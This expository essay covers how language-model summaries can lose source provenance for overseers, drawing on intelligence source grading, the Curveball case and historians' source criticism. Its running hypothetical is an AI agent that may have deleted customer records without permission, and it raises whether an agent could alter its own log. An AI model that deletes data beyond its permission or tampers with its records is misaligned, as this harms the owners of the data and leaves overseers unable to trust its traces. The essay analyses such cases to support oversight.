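# Preserving source provenance when language models summarize evidence for overseers

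## What source information an overseer needs

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it before it reached the reader. It matters to overseers, the people who must judge or approve something based on evidence that others, including AI systems, have gathered or condensed. An overseer might be an official deciding an asylum claim from an interview transcript, a minister reading an intelligence assessment, or a manager deciding whether to keep an AI system running. Few overseers have time to read the whole file, so they have always relied on summaries, and language models now write a growing share of them. A model's summary can keep the content of a file but lose the record of who said what and how they knew it.

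### One file and its summary

A small invented case makes the loss visible. A company runs an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools and carry out tasks by itself. Customer records have disappeared, and an overseer must decide whether the agent deleted them without permission. The evidence file holds four items:

- a system log with an entry for the deletion by the agent;
- a message from an engineer, who writes that a colleague told her there was no permission;
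- a ticket in the company's issue tracker, into which someone copied her message;
- a statement by the agent itself that it had permission.

A language model condenses this to nine words: "Staff confirmed that the agent deleted records without permission."

The word "staff" in the summary suggests at least two sources, but the file has only one, the engineer. The ticket repeats her message, so it isn't a second source. The colleague, who might actually know something, gave no statement in the file and isn't mentioned in the summary.

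The word "confirmed" is more damaging because a reader will reasonably assume that somebody checked. The engineer only passed on what someone told her, so her message is hearsay, meaning a report of what someone else said by a person who did not observe the matter.

The log, which is the best evidence in the file, supports the claim that the agent deleted records. But the sentence attributes this claim, like the rest, to staff and doesn't mention the log, so the overseer cannot tell that half the sentence rests on a machine record and the other half on a remark.

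The other half is "without permission". The log has no entry about permission either way, and the agent's denial no longer appears. An overseer may well give the agent's word little weight, since the agent is an interested party. But even a weak denial is useful, because the overseer can then ask who gave the permission, when, and where the record of it is.

A fuller summary might read: "The system log records the deletion. The evidence conflicts on permission. One engineer writes that a colleague told her the agent had no permission (a ticket repeats her message); the agent states that it had permission. The file contains no statement from the colleague and no record of a permission." This version is about fifty words long and may lead to the same verdict, since the agent may have had no permission. But it makes it fairly obvious that someone should talk to the colleague and look for a record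 of permission, while the nine-word version gives the overseer no reason to do anything except act on it.

### The cues

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has a common format for provenance records. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing something, which readers can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A complete record would be longer than most files, so an overseer needs only the source cues, meaning the information about a source that helps a reader decide how far to believe a claim. Seven source cues matter in the deletion file.

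Authorship means who made the claim. When a claim has been passed along several times, naming the last author is easiest but often least informative. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies (ODNI), tells analysts writing intelligence reports to cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. In the deletion file, that source is the engineer's message, not the ticket, and the colleague is the person to ask.

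Reliability is how often a source has been, or can be expected to be, right and honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts with a friend, a highly reliable sports reporter, telling you that your team won last night, and then a stranger telling you the same thing. You are clearly justified in believing the friend but much less clearly justified in believing the stranger, although their words are identical.

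Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. They worry mainly that people would otherwise be gullible, for example by believing a random blogger merely because they have no reason not to. Non-reductionists answer that this asks too much, since small children learn from their parents, and travellers from passers-by, without any such reasons. They hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some undefeated reason for doubt. On either view, an overseer with the nine-word summary lacks information needed to decide whether to believe the source. The word "staff" gives no basis for judging anybody reliable, and the summary omits the agent's denial, which is the obvious reason for doubt.

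Source access is whether the source was in a position to know. The engineer may be honest and competent and still not know who approved what. The advisory committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as the factors to consider in weighing a witness's testimony, with sincerity sometimes added as a fourth. Cross-examination is supposed to expose faults in all of them, but nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. An overseer can question the engineer about what she heard, but the engineer has no first-hand knowledge of whether permission existed.

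The legal definition of hearsay is wider than the everyday one used above. It covers any statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts, so an eyewitness's own letter can count. The committee still saw value in hearsay, and wrote in its notes that it is "clear folly" to do without evidence when the choice is between imperfect evidence and none. An overseer outside a courtroom has even less reason to discard the engineer's message, as long as it is labelled as hearsay.

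In *LaunderBench*, a test of how language models handle such chains, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) draw a narrower line between testimony and hearsay. Testimony comes from a source that directly established the fact, while hearsay has passed through at least one intermediary who did not. They point out that "X told me" could describe either one until the reader knows how X got the information. The colleague in the deletion file might be the manager who grants or refuses permissions, or might have heard a remark over lunch, and the engineer's message doesn't show which.

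Retrievability is whether the reader can find and open the original. It differs from source access, which concerns what the source could know, though people use the word "access" for both. A summary can link to the engineer's message without showing whether she could have known what she reported. The ODNI directive on sourcing calls for enough information for readers to judge the quality of the sources and to discover and retrieve them.

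Dates can resolve an apparent contradiction. If the colleague spoke on Monday and someone approved the deletion on Tuesday, the engineer and the agent are both right. The date of a document may also differ from the date of the information in it. For example, the ticket was written after the engineer's message but contains no newer information.

A claim's standing is its status in the source: observed, inferred, reported by another, rumoured, disputed or confirmed. In the file, a system recorded the deletion as it happened, while the missing permission is reported by another and disputed. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) set a related requirement for intelligence analysts, who must distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. The summary's author, human or machine, inferred "without permission" from conflicting evidence, and the overseer should be able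 to see that this is an inference.

Two reports are independent if they could have gone wrong separately. Corroboration means support from a second source that does not depend on the first. The ticket offers none, because any mistake in the engineer's message is also in the ticket. Larger cases are common on the web. Jiao and colleagues use the example of an invented town, Veramoor, for which every retrieved page gives 1204 as the founding date. All the citations lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. A research agent that reports the date as "widely documented" has counted repetitions of one guess as separate evidence, even if the date is right.

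Intelligence analysts put several of these cues into a source descriptor, a short statement of what affects one source's quality, such as its access, motive, bias or age. Some services also use formal grading scales. A descriptor for the agent's statement could be as short as "the agent under investigation; would know whether it received permission; has an interest in saying so". This source is hard to weigh because it has good access but a poor motive, and a single label like "low reliability" would hide the good access.

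### Flattened provenance and fabrication

The usual complaint about language models is that they make things up. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on summaries for analysts, describes hallucination as making statements that the source text does not support or even contradicts. For example, a summary of the deletion file would contain a hallucination if it mentioned a second agent or a fine from a regulator, because the file mentions neither.

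A summary has flattened provenance when claims of different origin and standing read alike. This can happen even if every claim has a basis in the file. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example from the stored memory of an AI agent. Someone tells the agent, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning," and the memory system stores that Alice was elevated to administrator status on 3 August 2026. A later step reads the memory and gives Alice access that she never had. Kwon comments that "nothing was hallucinated" and that the fact survived but its status as hearsay was lost.

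In the example, "promoted" has become "administrator status", which is more than the speaker said, and a strict checker might object to it. But even if the promotion were real, the memory would still be a bad one, because nobody reading it could tell that it began as a rumour. Kwon separates two kinds of harm. A memory is falsely confident when the rewrite removes a hedge or an attribution, and uncorrectable when the basis for the claim is gone and nobody can check it later. Factuality scores measure whether a text's claims are right, so they don't detect either harm.

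The nine-word summary is also a borderline case. "Staff confirmed" misstates the evidence, even if the agent did delete records without permission. A careful fact-checker with access to the file could catch the word "confirmed". If the summary is shortened to "The agent deleted records without permission", the false claim about staff is gone, but the reader knows less about the sources. So checking each claim for truth is not enough, and an edit that looks more cautious can sometimes make the problem harder to find.

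The loss also affects whoever reads the summary next. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 100 claims with weak origins, and it marked 97 correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers treated the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's label reduced that to 3.

### How a model produces a summary

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content in new words. According to B and colleagues, the methods from the main US evaluation conferences between 2001 and 2011 were largely extractive, and abstractive methods became practical later, with neural networks. Today's language models write abstractive summaries by default.

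Extractive and abstractive summaries lose different source information. An extract from the deletion file could include the engineer's sentence word for word, which would keep "a colleague told me". It could also leave out the agent's statement, because selecting sentences can drop sources. An abstractive summary can combine all four items in one sentence, which is its great advantage, but that sentence needs a verb to cover them, and "confirmed", "reported" and "heard" take up about the same space.

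In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question and places them in the model's input. The model can then base its answer on these passages and cite them, but it often sees only fragments of the original documents. A passage from the middle of a report may arrive without its title page, its date, or the paragraph where the author explains that the figures came from a third party.

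Attribution links a statement to the source that made it or to the passage that supports it. B and colleagues start from the position that analysts need attribution because they cannot report anything whose source they do not know. A link can fail in two ways that look the same on the page. It lacks citation correctness if the cited passage does not support the statement, and it lacks citation faithfulness if the model did not rely on that passage when it produced the statement. For example, a model can get a claim from somewhere else and then cite a passage that happens to agree with it.

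### Where overseers meet such summaries

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the agency plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis also said that the technology would not do analysts' thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). But *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the agency's own journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

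The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. The summaries deliberately had no references to the transcript, to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. Specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Among users, 23% were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

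A sample check found no effect on the quality of decisions, though the pilot was small and nobody measured whether the summaries distinguished what applicants saw from what they heard from others. "Police came to the house" and "my brother told me that police came to the house" are different evidence, and a caseworker whose summary has no references has to search the transcript to find out which one the applicant said. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the tool went into full use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer that month, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), described the tool as an aid and wrote that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. If they do, the transcript remains a safeguard, but the tool is justified by the time it saves, which puts pressure on them to read less.

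*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent trace" for the artefacts of an AI agent's run: its instructions, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and their results, its messages and its memory. The paper sorts the links in a trace by origin. The surrounding software logs "instrumented" links as they happen, a person or a model adds "inferred" links afterwards, and the agent itself supplies "declared" links, which are the weakest kind. In the deletion file, the log entry is instrumented, the agent's claim that it had permission is declared, and the verdict "without permission" is inferred.

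Wang and colleagues found that the monitoring systems they surveyed did not report protecting their traces against later changes, so how far an overseer can trust a trace depends on who holds it. An overseer monitoring an agent would want to know whether the agent could write to its own log.

Agents' stored memories are probably the hardest of these for an overseer to monitor, because usually the agent itself reads them. A note about Alice's promotion can remain stored for weeks after the conversation that could have corrected it, and the first thing a human sees may be the access she received because of it.

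## How intelligence agencies grade and describe sources

Intelligence usually passes through several people before it reaches its final reader. For example, an informant talks to an officer, the officer writes a report, an analyst combines it with other reports, and a minister reads a one-page summary. Agencies try to keep source information attached throughout, either as a short code on each report or as a written description.

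### The Admiralty Code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the best-known grading code, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. The code gives every report a letter for the source and a number for the information. A 2003 NATO agreement, *STANAG 2511*, defines the letters and numbers roughly as follows:

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
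| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly comes from a different source than what the agency already has |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: perhaps not independent, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
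| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts strongly with known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: a new source | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The grader picks a letter based on the source's record, then compares the information with everything else on the subject and picks a number. A usually reliable source with a probably true report gets B2. If the same source reports something that can't be checked against other information, the grade is B6. F and 6 come last on their scales, but they mean that the grader can't judge the source's reliability or the information's accuracy. A reader who mistakes them for the lowest grades will trust a new source less than one that has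 proved unreliable.

NATO requires graders to consider the letter and the number independently. Trusted sources make mistakes and liars sometimes tell the truth, so a report can deserve an A5, which means a trusted source has reported something improbable. Averaging the two marks would hide a useful warning that either the source is wrong this time or the agency's picture of the situation is.

The rule is hard to follow because a source's record is itself a reason to believe its reports. The number can be independent of the letter only if it measures how well the report fits with other information. Most of NATO's definitions describe the number that way, but a label like "probably true" can lead readers to treat it as the overall chance that the report is right.

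The deletion file shows what the code can and cannot express. Grading requires facts about each source's past performance, which the file doesn't contain, so suppose that the company's log has been wrong only once, the engineer's earlier incident reports were usually right, and the agent started work last week. Suppose also that the engineer wrote her message before the agent made its statement.

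| Item | Claim | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System log | The agent deleted the records | B2 | Good record; the missing records fit the entry, but the agent might be able to write to the log |
| Engineer's message | There was no permission | B6 | Usually right; nothing yet to compare the claim with |
| Ticket | There was no permission | None of its own | Copy of the engineer's message |
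| Agent's statement | There was permission | F5 | No record; contradicts the engineer's message |

The B in the engineer's grade rates her own reliability. Her colleague, who made the original remark, would get an F, but the code allows only one letter. An overseer who sees just "B6" might think that a usually reliable source knows about the permission.

A careless grader could also use the ticket to raise the engineer's message to 1, "confirmed by other sources". This would violate NATO's definition, which requires certainty that the information has a different origin. But the definition only helps if the grader notices that someone copied the message.

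The numbers also depend on the order in which the items arrive. If the agent had spoken first, its statement would get the 6 and the engineer's message would get the 5, even though the evidence would be the same. Neither the letter nor the number records a source's access or motive, so "F5" leaves out the agent's good access and its poor motive.

### How consistently people use the codes

Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that graders mostly choose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. Ten years later, work by Miron and colleagues suggested that graders use the source's reliability as a cue for the information's credibility, rather than the reverse. Some matching is natural, since good sources should produce more true reports. But if the number nearly always follows the letter, it adds little information, and graders will rarely record the A5 cases that justify having two scales.

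Readers have trouble with the codes too. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they read differently graded information about two camps and chose which camp the enemy was more likely to attack. In the other, they gave a probability for every code from A1 to E5. A captain who had picked a camp with an A3 report over one with a C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or the captain had given both codes the same probability. The vast majority of captains contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

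Mandel and colleagues (2023) suspected that the problem was mixed codes, which pair a good grade with a poor one. When analysts rated the same codes twice, their two ratings agreed better for consistent codes like A1 and E5 than for mixed codes like A5 and E1.

A later pair of experiments, with funding from Canada's defence department, tested this idea on two larger groups, 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain and 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Participants read the two scales and had to pass a short check on them. Each then saw six codes with no report attached: A1, A5, E1, E5 and two codes in between. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They gave every rating twice except the one for trustworthiness.

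Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, by about the same amount, and a good number helped more when the letter was also good. When the letter and number conflicted, the ratings depended on the question. Analysts rated E1, confirmed information from an unreliable source, as somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5, improbable information from a trusted source. But they rated A5 as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information and not the source. The public also rated A5 as more trustworthy, with no clear difference on accuracy. Neither group was clearly more willing to use one than the other. An overseer who asks whether evidence is trustworthy may therefore get a different answer from one who asks whether the same evidence is accurate.

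The experiments did not confirm that matching codes produce steadier ratings. Partly matching codes, such as A3, had the lowest error, and among the analysts, fully matching codes had the highest. The researchers attribute the 2023 result to its scoring method. Ratings for A1 and E5 lie near the ends of the slider, where the old formula tends to give a low error. The new formula calculates the error in two ways and uses the larger value. When the researchers applied it to the 2023 data, the advantage of matching codes disappeared there as well.

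The new formula is also biased, because it mildly penalises extreme ratings. A fairer test compares C3, whose letter and number match, with A5 and E1, whose letters and numbers don't, since all three should get middling ratings on average. In the 2023 data, one comparison favoured C3 and the other was inconclusive, so mixed codes may still be harder to use.

The analysts' results were broadly similar to the public's. This may be weak evidence about the effect of training, because only 62% of the analysts reported knowing the scales beforehand. All the participants also judged the codes without the reports, whereas a working analyst reads both.

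### Curveball

A grade on an individual report doesn't help a reader who sees only the finished assessment. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Their joint paper, a National Intelligence Estimate, relied heavily on the claim that Iraq could produce biological agents in mobile facilities. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, reported in 2005 that this claim came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. He had fabricated his account, and the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, found no evidence of mobile production.

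American officials had almost no contact with Curveball, and nobody who handled his information had vetted him. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. It passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence service, which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT officials regarded their service as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether the source was credible. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he claimed.

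The wording became firmer even though Curveball remained the main source throughout. In a December 2000 paper, intelligence analysts still referred to "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that the agencies could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001, CIA weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. By September 2002, CIA director George Tenet was telling Senate committees "we know" that Iraq had a mobile production capability.

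The October 2002 estimate described the single source as "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had described mobile facilities, but each had supplied only one report. One of them came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it failed to recall his report, and analysts began using the information again in July. Another took back his story in 2003. The WMD Commission observed that a more accurate presentation would have let senior officials see how narrow the evidence was.

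The estimate also called Curveball "an Iraqi defector deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his information was technically plausible (the number in the Admiralty Code), but a lay reader would take the phrase as a judgement of the man (the letter). The correct letter would have been F, meaning that his reliability could not be judged, at least when he first appeared. The estimate did not mention that the Americans had no direct access to him, or that the foreign service found him very difficult to handle.

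By then the CIA had several reasons for doubt:

- In 2000, an American official who met Curveball noticed that he spoke excellent English. The foreign service had given his lack of English as one reason why the Americans could not meet him. He also appeared to have a hangover.
- Two foreign services pointed out in 2001 that images of one site showed a wall across the path that his mobile trailers supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
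- In April 2002, a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

The clearest warning came that autumn, when the head of the CIA division responsible for relations with the foreign service had lunch with its representative and asked for a meeting with Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on to three offices but thought it was "no big deal". He could not imagine that Curveball was "it" and assumed that other sources supported the assessment.

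This official knew what was wrong with the source but not how much depended on him, and the readers of the estimate knew neither. A warning that would be routine for one source among twenty should stop the whole assessment if it concerns the only substantial source. An overseer therefore needs to know how good each source is and how much of the conclusion depends on it.

On 19 December a CIA officer from the same division argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to a certain location, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A CIA weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The next day an assistant to the CIA's deputy director summarised the discussion in a memo that began with five reasons for believing Curveball. The memo mentioned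 "legitimate questions" about him and, further down, that the foreign service might be downgrading its view, but its case for believing him left out the officer's argument about corroboration.

The division chief remembers warning both the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and Tenet before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations on 5 February 2003, but both men deny it. The WMD Commission concluded that the criticism seemed to weaken when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts on to Powell, although he and his staff had spent days trying to remove dubious material from the speech. The CIA did not recall Curveball's reporting until May 2004.

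Better source information might not have changed the outcome. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about many of the warning signs and still believed Curveball, partly because his story fit what they expected of Iraq. The commission also conceded that policymakers might have believed him even with a full description. But they would have known the risk, and somebody could have asked how strong the case was without him.

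### Many briefs from few sources

The WMD Commission said that the President's Daily Brief, a short collection of intelligence articles for the president and a few senior officials, had the same faults in magnified form. The commission saw only a limited selection of the articles about Iraq. Some credited information to several sources without making clear that it relied very heavily on one of them. Others used material from a known fabricator months after the notice about him. The commission also said that constant repetition "left an impression of many corroborating reports" when there were very few sources (quoted in UPI, 2005).

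Readers caused some of this repetition. When an official asked a follow-up question about an article, the agencies typically circulated the answer in the same format. One official with a strong interest in Iraq could generate a series of articles, and colleagues would see a large volume of reporting on the subject even if none of it came from a new source. Automatic summaries have the same problem, since a model can easily summarise the same unchanged file every morning.

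Length can also mislead readers. The October 2002 estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the average. The commission thought the length made the evidence seem plentiful and encouraged people to read only the key judgements at the front, which had fewer caveats. These are the commission's inferences about readers, and it hedged its claim about the daily briefs, writing that they "likely" conveyed more certainty than they should have.

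### Source descriptions under ICD 206

Two years after the commission's report, ODNI issued a directive on sourcing, ICD 206. The current version, from January 2015, applies to specified types of analytic product and, with limited exceptions, requires every version an agency distributes to include sourcing information.

The basic tool is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote that analysts must add whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The note gives the source's originator, date, title, page number where there is one, and an identifier that lets a reader find the document. Background reading goes in a separate, optional list. Analysts may not add items to that list just to show how much research they did, so a long list of references shouldn't make the evidence look broader than it is.

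One practical reason to prefer the most original usable source is that even a faithful summary doesn't show visual signs of forgery, such as a wrong stamp. Another Iraq case illustrates this. In early 2002 the CIA had a report that supposedly contained the "verbatim text" of an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. An Italian journalist gave the underlying documents to the US embassy in Rome that October, but CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and the agency kept repeating its conclusion without checking them. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. The WMD Commission recounts that the letterhead and stamps were wrong, the signatures were forged, and one document mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

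The source descriptor covers a source's quality and any large gap between the date of the information and the date of the document that contains it. Under the directive, the descriptor should preferably appear in the main text, where readers are more likely to see it. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public sources, but for intelligence and diplomatic reports they must take the descriptor from the source document and indicate and explain any substantial change.

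In the deletion file, for example, "an engineer who heard it from a colleague" could become "an engineer with knowledge of the matter". The new version is smoother, but it makes a claim about her access that the file does not support. An analyst working under ICD 206 would have to mark the change and give a reason for it, and there is no reason to give here. This rule is probably the most useful one in the directive for language model summaries, because models reword by default and do not normally mark the changes.

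A source summary statement describes the sources as a group. It should explain their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgements, and which really corroborate or contradict each other. For the 2002 estimate, it could have been as short as this: "One source, whom no US agency has vetted, supplied about 100 reports on mobile facilities. The others supplied one each." It would also have given the division chief the information he was missing. ODNI "strongly encourages" these statements but does not require them.

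ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) also sets rules for the judgements that analysts base on their sources. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. The two are still related, because an analyst who puts an event at 99% has left very little room for error and cannot sensibly claim low confidence.

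ICD 203 also requires analysts to state whether a major judgement has changed since earlier papers and to explain what new information or reasoning changed it. Earlier estimates had concluded that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the October 2002 estimate concluded that it had them. An accurate explanation of that change would have directed readers to Curveball's reporting.

These rules help an agency pass on what it already knows about a source, not produce new knowledge. A descriptor taken from Defense HUMINT's reports could not have included doubts that Defense HUMINT did not have. The CIA's operational messages about Curveball's behaviour went to its own weapons analysts but not to analysts at other agencies, so those other analysts could not have included the information in their source descriptors.

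Withdrawn reports can stay in circulation, as when material from the fabricator in the exile group kept reappearing after the notice about him. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence* (2020) bans older titles such as "burn notice" and "fabrication notice" in favour of standard categories that distinguish spelling corrections from changes of substance. Clearer labels should help recipients, but someone still has to find the assessments that used a withdrawn report.

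Secrecy limits how much sourcing information agencies share. A sanitised copy, which omits the most sensitive details, should still contain sourcing information, but the agency can modify or remove it where necessary. ODNI requires agencies to remove the sourcing entirely from public releases. The full version remains on file as the document of record. A language model working from the public version cannot recover the missing descriptors, so any it supplied in a summary would be made up.

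### AI tools and data resellers

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, *Citation and Reference for Publicly Available Information*, which extends these rules to AI tools. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. In the new standard, ODNI also tells agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

ICS 206-01 treats an AI tool as a source that analysts must cite in enough detail for readers to judge its output. Pangea Research's guide, which quotes the standard at length, explains that the same model can give different results when its settings or prompt change. A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name, the model version and its relevant parameters, the origin of the training data, and performance measures such as precision (the share of the tool's hits that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

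Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's sample descriptors, which names a text-generating platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader can learn from this descriptor how the text was produced and try to repeat the process, but can't tell whether the model used National Geographic at all or which of its statements about Beijing are right. A tool's training data and average accuracy are also poor guides to a single sentence. They describe the tool's general record, much like a letter in the Admiralty Code, so the reader still needs an assessment of the sentence itself, like the code's number.

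The standard has a stricter rule for citing data resellers. Many commercial platforms collect material from elsewhere, such as social media posts, and add locations or an automatic estimate of the writer's mood before selling it. When the provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and any changes or additions made to it. If an analyst cites only the platform, readers cannot tell the original post from the platform's estimates about it.

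A model that summarises a file is similar to a reseller, because it changes other people's statements and passes them on. If an overseer learns only the model's name, version and prompt, the summary of the deletion file still omits the engineer and her colleague. The reseller rule would require that summary to include the engineer's name, a link to her message, and a note that the model had changed "a colleague told me" to "staff confirmed".

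The amount of sourcing required depends on the product. A finished assessment needs citations with descriptors, a daily media digest only has to identify where each item came from, and an internal database needs no formal citations. Pangea Research adds that when a rapidly changing source helped shape the conclusions, the agency must preserve a record of it for at least a year. A link alone may lead to a page that no longer contains what the analyst read.

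ICS 206-01 is a standard for public and commercial information. ICD 206 also covers assessments that rely on secret reports, but its text dates from 2015 and has no specific rule for AI tools. It requires agencies to report any new type of source that doesn't fit its list, so that ODNI can consider further guidance.

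## How historians test a source

Historians usually can't go back to a source with another question, as an intelligence officer sometimes can, because their sources are dead. Often nobody recorded how reliable those sources were, so historians have had to learn to judge a source largely from the document itself. Two manuals from around 1900 set out the method, one by the German historian Ernst Bernheim and the other, *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), by the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos.

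Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie* (1903) divides source criticism into two parts. The historian first decides whether to admit a source as historical evidence (external criticism), then establishes whether the events it describes really happened (internal criticism). Langlois and Seignobos break both parts down into detailed questions that a reader can ask about any document.

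### Who made the document

Historians begin external criticism by trying to establish who wrote a source, when and where. A signature or title page is only presumptive evidence of these facts, and sometimes weak evidence. In the 1860s the forger Denis Vrain-Lucas sold the mathematician Michel Chasles letters written in French and signed with the names of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene.

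Historians check a label like this against the document's handwriting, its vocabulary and the standard phrases that officials of the period used. They also look at which events the author mentions. The document can't be older than the latest event its author knows about, and silence about a later event that the author would surely have mentioned suggests that the document was written before that event.

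Many documents have more than one author. Medieval writers continued each other's chronicles without marking where their own work began, and copyists moved notes from the margin into the text. Other authors borrowed from older books. Einhard's ninth-century life of Charlemagne takes some passages from Suetonius, who wrote about Roman emperors 700 years earlier. A reader who doesn't know this will treat Suetonius's description of a Roman emperor as evidence about Charlemagne.

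Langlois and Seignobos praise a simple practice of German and English editors, who printed borrowed passages in small type and original ones in larger type. Readers could see at a glance that some famous chronicles were almost entirely borrowed.

### When several accounts are one

Before printing, texts survived as copies of copies. Editors work out which copy came from which by comparing mistakes. Several scribes are very unlikely to make the same odd mistakes in the same places by chance, so copies that share them must descend from one another or from a lost copy that already had them. Shared correct passages are weaker evidence, since any number of careful scribes can copy the same words correctly. An editor can use the shared mistakes to draw a family tree of the manuscripts, called a stemma, and set aside every copy whose parent survives.

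Suppose that twenty manuscripts of a text survive, and eighteen have one wording of a sentence while two have another. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the remaining one, the eighteen count as only one source for their wording. Older manuscripts are also not always more reliable, because a sixteenth-century copy of a good lost manuscript is better evidence than a careless copy from the twelfth century.

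Historians apply the same reasoning to different authors' accounts of an event. They treat shared wording, or the same details in the same order, as evidence of copying. Events are complicated enough that two people who watch one separately will notice different things and describe them differently. Langlois and Seignobos compare detecting copied accounts to marking exams, where shared errors reveal copying between two candidates who sat next to each other, even if one carefully reworded the other's answers.

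Sources that agree may all depend on one of them, as three English chronicles show. A reader may find the same event from the reign of King John, who died in 1216, in the chronicles of Roger of Wendover, Matthew Paris and Matthew of Westminster, often in the same words. Paris entered Wendover's monastery, St Albans, only in 1217, and for John's reign he mostly copied Wendover's chronicle and added to it. Matthew of Westminster never existed, and the chronicle under his name was compiled almost entirely from the other two. The reader therefore has one witness, Wendover, and still has to ask who told him. Paris's additions may come from another informant or may be embellishment, so they don't count as a second witness without some sign of where he got them.

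Two accounts that match in every detail are weaker evidence than two that differ in most respects but agree on a few points, because a complete match probably results from copying.

The method can fail when scribes combined several manuscripts, which tangles the shared mistakes, or when too many of the intermediate copies are lost. Different wording doesn't prove independence either, because several witnesses may have let one of them write the account, or may have had the same interests and prejudices. Langlois and Seignobos therefore argue that historians should not count two statements as separate evidence until they have reason to think them independent. This rule will sometimes discard real corroboration, but assuming independence helped lead to one Iraqi engineer being described as "multiple sensitive sources".

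### What the author meant, knew and wanted

Internal criticism begins by establishing what the text means. Words change meaning between periods, regions and writers, so Langlois and Seignobos insist on reading a whole text before quoting a phrase from it. The historian then asks whether the author was honest and whether the author was right.

Some reasons for dishonesty are obvious, such as money, party loyalty or vanity. Others are easy to overlook. Officials must often record that everyone followed the procedure, so the minutes of a meeting can be right about the decision and wrong about the hour or who attended. Writers also distort events to please their readers or to make a better story. Vivid detail doesn't prove that an account is true, because a liar can invent it.

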